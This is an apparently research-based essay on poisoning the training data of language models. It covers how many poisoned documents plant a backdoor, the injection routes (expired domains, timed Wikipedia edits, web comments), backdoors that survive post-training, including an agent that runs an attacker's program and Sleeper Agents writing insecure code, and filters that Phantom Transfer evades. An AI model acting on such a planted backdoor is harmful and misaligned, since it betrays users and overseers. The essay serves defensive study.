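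The Enron attack needed only about 124 poisoned emails among 4,137 clean ones. A filter that discards any email whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away would catch a single poisoned email that repeats the word "invoice" eighty times. But if the attacker added six such emails, each would have five close neighbours, and the filter would keep them all.

Clustering also helps against a filter that trains a classifier on all the data and discards whatever it fits badly. Fitting one strange email barely reduces the classifier's training error, but fitting one email in a cluster fits them all. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering needn't weaken an attack on the two-category classifiers they studied, because poison at two distinct points, one in each category, can do whatever a more scattered set can. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get around that by adding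 a little random variation.

Filters based on averages are harder to fool this way, since 3% of the data can't move an average far. To get past these filters, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging points within the filter's limits. In one version, they first chose a classifier that made many test errors but fitted the clean training data fairly well. They then looked for poison that would make the defender's training produce that classifier. This took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron emails to 17%, while a method that adjusted the poison step by step took almost five hours.

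The filters stopped all the older poisoning attacks tested but failed against attacks designed to get past them. Defences against evasion attacks have failed in the same way.

But these attackers had advantages that a web poisoner lacks. They knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test questions. When the defender used a different training method or measure of error, the filter that discards badly fitted examples greatly reduced the damage. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to form sentences, so a person reading them might have noticed something odd. Lu and colleagues add that such attacks are much less effective on neural networks. The attacks also raised the overall error rate, which a developer with clean test data would notice.

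Clustering could still help a poisoner who targets a language model. The several hundred "marzipan lighthouse" pages support one another much as the six emails do, and the poisoner can vary the wording so that deduplication doesn't remove them. A defender could look for clusters instead of isolated outliers, but the web has many harmless clusters, such as fan sites for an obscure band.

The best defence against an attacker who rehearses is to change the training recipe after the poison is in place. Zhang, Song and their colleagues note that one earlier kind of poison became less effective as the trainer strengthened its adversarial training. A developer could also choose a new private filter after a crawl has finished. Keeping the filter secret should help more than secrecy does against jailbreaks, because a poisoner can't probe the filter. But the change has to affect the poison, and a developer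 who doesn't know what the poison looks like can only guess which changes would.

### Repeated attempts

A poisoner can leave the same pages online for years, and each new model trained on them is another chance for the attack to work. If the attack has a 5% chance of working on any one model and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works on at least one of 20 models is about 64%. A poisoner who wants a backdoor in any widely used model has a chance with every developer's releases, while each developer has to protect all of its own.

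Each release also gives the poisoner some feedback, because they can type the trigger into the new model and see how it responds. A careful poisoner could publish ten sets of pages, each written in a different style and with its own trigger, and learn from a single release which styles got through.

In practice the attempts are far from independent, because a filter that blocks the pages one year will probably block them the next. If every model used the same filter and it blocked the pages, 20 attempts would be no better than one. Feedback is also slow, and a poisoner may not be able to tell whether an attack failed because of the filters or post-training.

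Repeated attempts leave evidence too. A developer who discovers one campaign can search Common Crawl's archive for other pages on the same sites, including ones the poisoner has since deleted. Someone who keeps typing a strange phrase into a company's chatbot may appear in the company's logs. These traces help only after the developer has found a first sign of poisoning, but they make a long campaign riskier for the attacker than a single attempt.

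### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer who doesn't know the trigger has a great many possibilities to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. At a hundredth of a cent per test, trying each one once would cost $250,000, which a large company could afford, but trying every three-word phrase would cost $12.5 billion. Even then, the tester would have to recognise the planted behaviour, and a subtle weakness in code is much easier to miss than gibberish.

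Cryptography makes a more extreme attack possible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on ordinary applications, but the company can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

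One way to do this uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest and, if it is, overrides the model's decision. The bank could test millions of applications and almost certainly never find one with a valid signature. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This version hides the backdoor only from someone who sends inputs and reads the answers. An expert who examined the network itself might find the signature checker.

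Another version stays hidden even from an expert who has the entire network and its training data. It works on a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the network's answer by making a small change to an input. A program that could efficiently distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

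Someone who can only publish web pages can't edit the network or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. Their theorems are a good reason to distrust a model from an untrusted supplier, and perhaps to worry about a dishonest employee, but they don't prove that a poisoner can hide a backdoor.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if it enters only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of examples, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. The poisoner therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

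Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 example triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93%. In another test, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both groups of models did no better than chance.

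The proof, however, assumes that the defender has the examples, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor lacks. Kaneko also tried getting them from a program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but when all ten pieces of a trigger had to appear together, the defender usually failed to learn the rule accurately. In both cases, the program had been given the response the attacker planted, which helped its search. The proof also does not cover poison whose text the attacker has optimised using a secret key.

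A trigger can be very hard to find because there are so many possibilities to search, but clues can narrow the search. A developer can search the training data for rare phrases that always come before the same odd behaviour, and can examine the model's internal activity. A poisoner has to avoid leaving clues in either place without knowing where the developer will look.

### Undoing a successful attack

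A company can replace a broken filter in a few days, but a backdoor learned in pretraining is mixed in with everything else the model learned. Suppose a developer has to retrain a model with 100 billion parameters on 9.7 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ in total. A thousand chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 168 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $8 million, and far more for a larger model. The developer would then have to repeat post-training.

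Retraining also won't remove a backdoor if the poison is still in the data. A developer who knows the trigger can search for the pages that contain it, but one who knows only that the model sometimes writes insecure code could pay to train a new model and get the same backdoor.

But retraining is usually a last resort. The developer can block inputs that contain a known trigger or train the model further to respond normally to it. If the poison entered during post-training, the developer needs to repeat only that stage. However, nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Kaneko notes that blocking individual triggers fails when an attacker can keep producing new ones. Further training may not completely remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can build a network that this kind of training doesn't change, though a poisoner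 cannot build one.

### Voting among separately trained models

Certified defences against poisoning limit the damage without requiring the defender to find the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues' upper limit on the damage is of little use to a developer who suspects poison, because calculating it requires clean data. A more practical method splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each document to a part using only the document's text, so adding a document affects only one model.

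If the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, each poisoned document can at most take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The answer therefore can't change as long as

number of poisoned documents < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

With 1,000 models and a vote of 800 to 150, adding 324 documents could not change the answer, whatever they contained. That is more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A developer who later finds the poison has to retrain only the models trained on it.

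This method is hard to use with language models. Splitting Reflection's 9.7 trillion tokens of English web text into 1,000 parts would leave each model with 9.7 billion, about a six-hundredth of what Ettinger and colleagues used in pretraining. The models would be much weaker, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 for every answer. With ten parts, each model would get 970 billion tokens, but even a unanimous vote would guarantee safety against only four poisoned documents. Voting is also awkward when the answer is an essay or a program, because two models rarely write the same one. They could vote on each token in turn instead.

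The guarantee covers the worst case, in which one document is enough to take over a model. If each of the ten models actually took 250 documents to backdoor, an attacker would need at least 1,250 to overturn a unanimous vote. The method might therefore protect a language model much better than it guarantees, but that extra protection is unproven. For a spam filter or another small classifier, which takes little compute to train many times, the guarantee alone may justify the extra training.

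## How much poison a model needs, how it gets in and whether it lasts

These defences matter little if nobody can poison a large model in practice. An attacker has to write enough documents to teach the behaviour and get them into the crawl and past the filters. The behaviour then has to survive post-training. Researchers have measured each step, but mostly in separate experiments with different kinds of poison, so their most alarming results don't combine into one working attack.

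### The number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points to each of the eight combinations of size and data, and ran each setup three times.

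Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

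The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the smallest successful attack used

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion tokens. The poison worked just as well in the larger model, even though it was over 20 times more diluted.

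As with the "marzipan lighthouse" pages, almost none of the extra clean text contradicts the planted pattern. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Using 250 poisoned documents doesn't leave an attacker much margin. Anthropic's charts show that the two largest models barely responded to the trigger until they had been trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect rose steeply. In the runs with 250 documents, the trigger's final effect on the smallest model was roughly half its effect on the others.

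Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on, not on their share.

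How the poisoned samples were grouped during training did matter. A model trains on its data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total, possibly because it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 samples. So the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack, even within this study.

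They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the behaviour was harmful: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learned to refuse dangerous requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack success rate S roughly followed

S = 0.86 × n^−(0.86^b)

where n is the number of training examples and b is how many of them are poisoned. On this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the attacker four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit their results about as well, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

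They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch changes the model, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, a learning rate 16 times lower raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

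These results are strong evidence that the percentage assumption was wrong for simple backdoors, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could make a commercial model do something dangerous. The only harmful behaviour in the study came from fine-tuning, where the attacker needs access to a small dataset that developers usually choose with care. In the pretraining experiments, the backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch to German. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training, and says it is unclear whether the near-constant number would hold for such behaviours or for larger models.

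A 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the models in this study trained on little text for their size. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, about 23 times as many as the largest model here trained on. Souly and colleagues exceeded the standard ratio of text to model size only for their two smaller sizes, where they doubled it. If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on the 9.7 trillion tokens that Reflection kept, the poison would be about one token in 23 million. The experiments don't rule that out, but they don't come close to testing it. The pattern also has exceptions, including a 2026 attack that depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned documents.

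### Buying domains and timing edits

As Anthropic argued, the harder task for an attacker is getting documents into the training data. Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two methods that guarantee that the poison gets into the data.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains that appear in its list of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images) or in the similar COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

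Publishers can guard against this by listing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Downloaders can then reject any file that doesn't match its hash. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. However, the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture. All ten were image datasets, so we can infer little from the prices about the cost of poisoning the text that language models train on.

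The other method uses Wikipedia, which does supply text to most language models. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably disappear before anyone copies it. But Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, and the software that makes it visits articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when the software would reach a given article and edit the article just before. Editors would then correct the live page, but the snapshot would keep the false version. Wikipedia could prevent this by visiting articles in a random order or by holding back recent edits until moderators had checked them.

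*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses timed Wikipedia edits to argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of a model's training data. By a conservative estimate, such edits could alter 6.5% of the text in English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the original OLMo models, so the attacker could reach a little under 0.3% of the total. That share depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, the much larger collection behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents.

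If an attacker needs a few hundred documents rather than a percentage of the training data, Wikipedia's share of that data hardly matters. It would be harder to make a few hundred strange edits, each within minutes of the right moment, without attracting attention. The poisoned text would still have to get past the developer's filters, and Carlini and colleagues didn't test whether it would.

### Posting comments across the web

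In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues published *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study of how far planted text gets. Their attacker uses a program to post comments under other people's articles, much as spammers do, without owning any websites or buying any domains. Some of those pages later end up in Common Crawl.

They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

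P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own and ran the software that extracts text for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of them. They then applied the Dolma 3 filters. Rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, or about 5.5% overall. So

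P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The introduction to the study gives 0.15%.) An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

A program could handle those 190,000 pages, but it would have to post on only about 6,300 of them. Nearly 97% have no comments, so it could skip those.

The filters also assess each page as a whole, so a short comment barely affects whether the page passes. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback about which had passed, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. A poisoner is therefore unlikely to gain much from testing different wordings on public filters, but could use them to find pages that already pass and comment only on those. If those pages changed little before the next crawl, about 350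 comments would be enough to get 250 into the data.

Other parts of the estimate make the attack look too easy. It assumes every page with comments accepts new ones, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only pages that don't require an account would have to try about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000. Many sites also have moderators or software that blocks automated posting. Graf and colleagues couldn't measure how often these defenses would work, because that would have meant spamming real websites. They tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment sections they found.

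The biggest problem is that the planted comments were very short. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker needs about 34 comments to replace each document:

250 × 1,680 / 50 = 8,400 comments

At the same inclusion rate, that means trying more than 6 million pages, or posting on about 210,000 pages with comment sections. Nobody knows whether this adjustment is right, because Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length. A short comment might teach the link between trigger and response almost as well as a long document. But 190,000 pages is best read as the number the attack would need if length made no difference.

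The two figures also come from different kinds of poison. The 250 documents contained random tokens, while the comments were fluent claims that one company's products were better than another's. A comment full of random tokens would look like spam to a moderator and perhaps to a filter. A fluent comment is easier to place, but there is no comparable finding that 250 fluent comments are enough to make a model repeat their claim.

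Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Reaching 0.13% would require a comment on every suitable page in the crawl, and a page counts as poisoned even if the comment is a small part of it. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, comments of 50 tokens on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.0065% of the text. Most experiments on whether poison lasts have used 0.1%, about 15 times as much.

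Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This is a strong defence against odd-looking triggers but a weak one against propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves what a page says. In a test on pages that had already passed the filters, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%, but 65.3% of the claims about companies survived.

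Advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning, even though they also put an outsider's words on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. The crawler saves a page before its advertisements load, so it mostly records empty slots.

An attacker can also publish whole pages on their own sites, which avoids moderators and allows documents of any length. But the crawler has to find those sites, and a developer who becomes suspicious can drop an entire site at once. Comments scattered over thousands of respectable pages are harder to remove. The developer would have to strip out all comment sections, which Graf and colleagues suggest as one defence, or compare successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. The "defense-favored" argument depends on the developer making a check of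 this kind.

### What post-training removes

Post-training can undo an attack that has passed every filter. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this starting from pretraining. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison written as conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained the models on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, as a developer would.

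Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The first was a backdoor that made models produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger, and in some models it still worked every time. The second backdoor made models repeat their instructions back to the user, which could expose a company's private prompt. The third attack had no trigger and made models favour certain products and false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

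The gibberish attack also survived when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the data. That is a million tokens, a little over twice what Souly and colleagues used in their smallest successful attack. So a gibberish backdoor of about that size could probably last, at least through light post-training.

Another experiment from the same year suggested that harmful backdoors could last too. As Souly and colleagues describe it, Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave after a trigger, for example by writing code with security holes. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues planted it after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which someone who can only publish web pages could not do.

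To test whether the poison's effects last, Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The model's tendency to switch to German faded slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in clean training removing about the same amount. The rate of decline also depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to say why.

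They then trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

Graf and colleagues tested their claims about companies on models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised this rate by 19 percentage points after pretraining. Only 2.6 points of that increase remained after the model was trained on examples of good answers. They used 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so 2.6 points could easily be noise.

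### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a backdoor that was both harmful and durable in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that program at any time, so one backdoor would allow many different attacks.

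They compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already appear on a target company's computers. Someone who can insert a trigger could often just try a prompt injection instead, but this objection doesn't apply to the second trigger because the victim supplies it.

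They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poison. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note saying that files at a certain path require the command. The plain statements worked far better. After all the post-training, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests containing an "anthropic" path with plain statements, compared with 3.2% with imitated conversations.

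Counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries works makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, though the measure makes sense for an attacker who needs only one victim. The success rate per try was 50.9%. With the rare punctuation marks, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of requests, and the rate per try was 1.8%. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would have had at least one success, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on a few requests and never on most.

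Post-training made this backdoor stronger. Straight after pretraining, the largest model ran the command on only 30.2% of requests with an "anthropic" path, because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Training on good answers taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. Later preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, which took about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. They tried smaller amounts only with the rare punctuation marks and only in single runs. With 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as in the gibberish attack, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries worked. A backdoor that works this rarely might still be useful against an agent with millions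 of users, but it wouldn't give an attacker reliable control.

Getting 500,000 such documents into a dataset through comments would take a huge effort. They contain about 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues tested. At the inclusion rate they reported, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 1.5 billion pages. Posting longer documents on the attacker's own sites would be more realistic, though half a million pages about the same odd command would be much easier for a developer to notice.

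### Why the results conflict

The table shows what remained after post-training. All the experiments used poison equal to 0.1% of the pretraining data, except those by Souly and colleagues, who added their poison to a partly trained model.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion parameters | Up to 100% of prompts |
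| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 7 billion | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | 6.9 billion | Almost none |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company | 1.3 billion | 2.6 points left of 19 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program, "anthropic" path | 4 billion | 50.9% of tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program, rare punctuation | 4 billion | 1.8% of tries |

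Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the post-training covered. Zhang and colleagues' safety data was full of harmful requests with acceptable answers, so the backdoor for harmful requests had to compete with training on the same subject. Souly and colleagues likewise trained their model on its choice of language, which was what the backdoor affected. Ordinary post-training has no examples of how to respond to a strange string or a particular file path, so it leaves those associations in place. If this is right, safety training defends fairly well against planted jailbreaks but poorly against behaviours that nobody thought to train against. Hu and colleagues say that Souly and colleagues' backdoors survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues' appendix reports the opposite.

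This doesn't fully explain why a preference for certain products lasted in one study and mostly vanished in another. Neither attack used a trigger, so any ordinary conversation about products could have weakened the preference. The results may conflict partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and a shift of two or three points might qualify. They also trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, while Graf and colleagues used fewer for smaller models.

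The variety of the poison may also matter. For each pair of companies, Graf and colleagues drew on only 40 short examples, which would each have to appear about 26,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's data. A model trained on the same sentences that often may have memorised them without learning a general preference. Deduplication would also remove most of the copies. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 10,000 topics and 50 styles, and their backdoor worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poison. They didn't test a less varied version, so it remains a guess that variety made the difference.

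### Larger models

The effect of model size is just as unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that success with the "anthropic" path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Sleeper Agents* also found larger models harder to clean. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size in only one of their attacks, the one that exposed prompts.

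Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, which are far larger than theirs. But their trend rests on only three model sizes, and results at the middle size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three otherwise identical runs. They also departed from ordinary practice by training the smaller models on as much text as the largest, so the differences between models may not be due to size alone.

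Commercial developers also do more training after a model has trained on poisoned data. Olmo 3's midtraining alone used 100 billion tokens of text from selected sources, as many tokens as Hu and colleagues used in their entire pretraining. None of the persistence experiments in the table included such a stage. Backdoors decay slowly under clean training, which suggests that midtraining would weaken them, but perhaps not by much if the decline is logarithmic.

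Outside researchers can rarely afford to train a model large enough to settle this, but developers train such models anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. A developer could do this with a few thousand documents and a trigger that makes the model recite a nursery rhyme. The developer would learn how much poison a model of that size needs and whether the company's own post-training removes the backdoors.

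## Whether defenders can find poison in the data or the model

A developer searching for a real attacker's poison doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour, as they would if they had planted a nursery rhyme themselves. They can search the data before training or the model afterwards. Searching the data first can stop an attack before anyone pays for a training run.

### Filters for training data

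A word-frequency check compares the suspect dataset with a trusted one. For each word w, it calculates

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / [f(w, trusted) + s]

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above some threshold, which the defender sets by deciding how many clean examples they can afford to lose. If "marzipan" is one word in 10,000 in the suspect data and one in 10 million in the trusted data, its ratio is close to 1,000, and every page that mentions it goes. Poison written in ordinary words would pass.

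A language model can act as a judge instead. It reads up to 1,000 examples together, describes anything suspicious they have in common, and then goes through the whole dataset removing examples that fit the description. Reading many examples at once helps because some poison is visible only as a pattern, such as 300 recipes that all praise the same country.

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites every answer, doesn't require the defender to find the poison.

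Other methods represent each example as a list of numbers taken from inside a model, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Activation clustering groups these lists and flags any small, separate group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the examples vary most and removes those furthest out along it.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first tried some of these filters on attacks that other researchers had published. In one dataset, the trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The word-frequency check and the judge each caught every poisoned example without any information about the attack, although the judge also removed 6% of the clean ones. Both also caught every poisoned example in a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Hitler, but there the word-frequency check could compare the data with a clean version, and the judge had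 a description of the attack. Given the same kinds of information, the judge caught every poisoned example in a third dataset, built around Israeli dishes, but the word-frequency check caught none.

They also rebuilt an attack in which replies that look harmless on their own, such as the name of a flower, encode answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge that had been given the code removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

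Filters like these would presumably also catch the documents behind the 250-document result, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. The main difficulty on web data would be false alarms. Losing 6% of a 50,000-example dataset does little harm, but losing 6% of the 9.7 trillion tokens that Reflection kept would mean discarding about 580 billion tokens.

### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

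Some poison contains nothing for a judge to notice. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer something such as owls, then had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. One explanation is that models link certain tokens internally, so training on a particular number also makes "owl" more likely. Other researchers have found that the change in the student closely resembles the effect of shifting its internal activity in a single direction.

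Subliminal learning was not a very practical attack, because it mostly failed when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, and few developers train on lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues developed Phantom Transfer, an attack with neither limitation. In their experiments, a teacher with a hidden preference wrote brief answers to everyday requests, and they discarded any answer that revealed the preference. They kept answers such as "59°" in reply to a question about converting a temperature. Student models from other companies still acquired the preference, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when it trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3.

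The targets were the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. The experiment measured success by asking each student model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counting how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers named the target 0.25% of the time. The table gives averages for answers written by Gemma 3, across the four targets and four student models. The oracle versions of the filters had information that no real defender would have.

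| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51% |
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency | 4–5% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle version with a clean copy of the data | 4–5% | 53% |
| Judge | About 1% or less | 53% |
| Judge, oracle version told the attack and its target | 1–6% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | None | 36% |

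Removing examples at random can't have strengthened the attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% is probably noise. Most of the other differences are no bigger. Only paraphrasing clearly helped, and it still left the preference in place more than a third of the time.

The filters also flagged little or no more of the poisoned data than of clean data. The word-frequency check flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, not much less than it flagged of the poisoned ones. The judge without inside information flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset, a larger share than it flagged of the poisoned ones.

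Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on one student model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for structure in numerical representations of the examples, and the attack still succeeded 30–82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets. It identified the right category for only about 40% of examples, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced the attack's success to zero for Stalin but left it at 34–56% for the other targets.

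The oracle judge did poorly partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove any answer with a detectable leaning. A stronger judge might find more of the poison. But real poisoners could screen their data with a public judge in the same way, and when Koh and colleagues tested older filters, poison designed to evade them got through.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between topics and subtle habits of wording, and that a student can pick these up from thousands of answers even if no single answer shows them. Open-ended requests, which give the teacher more choice of words, made the attack much stronger. If they are right, defenders have no especially poisonous examples to remove.

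### How much Phantom Transfer proves

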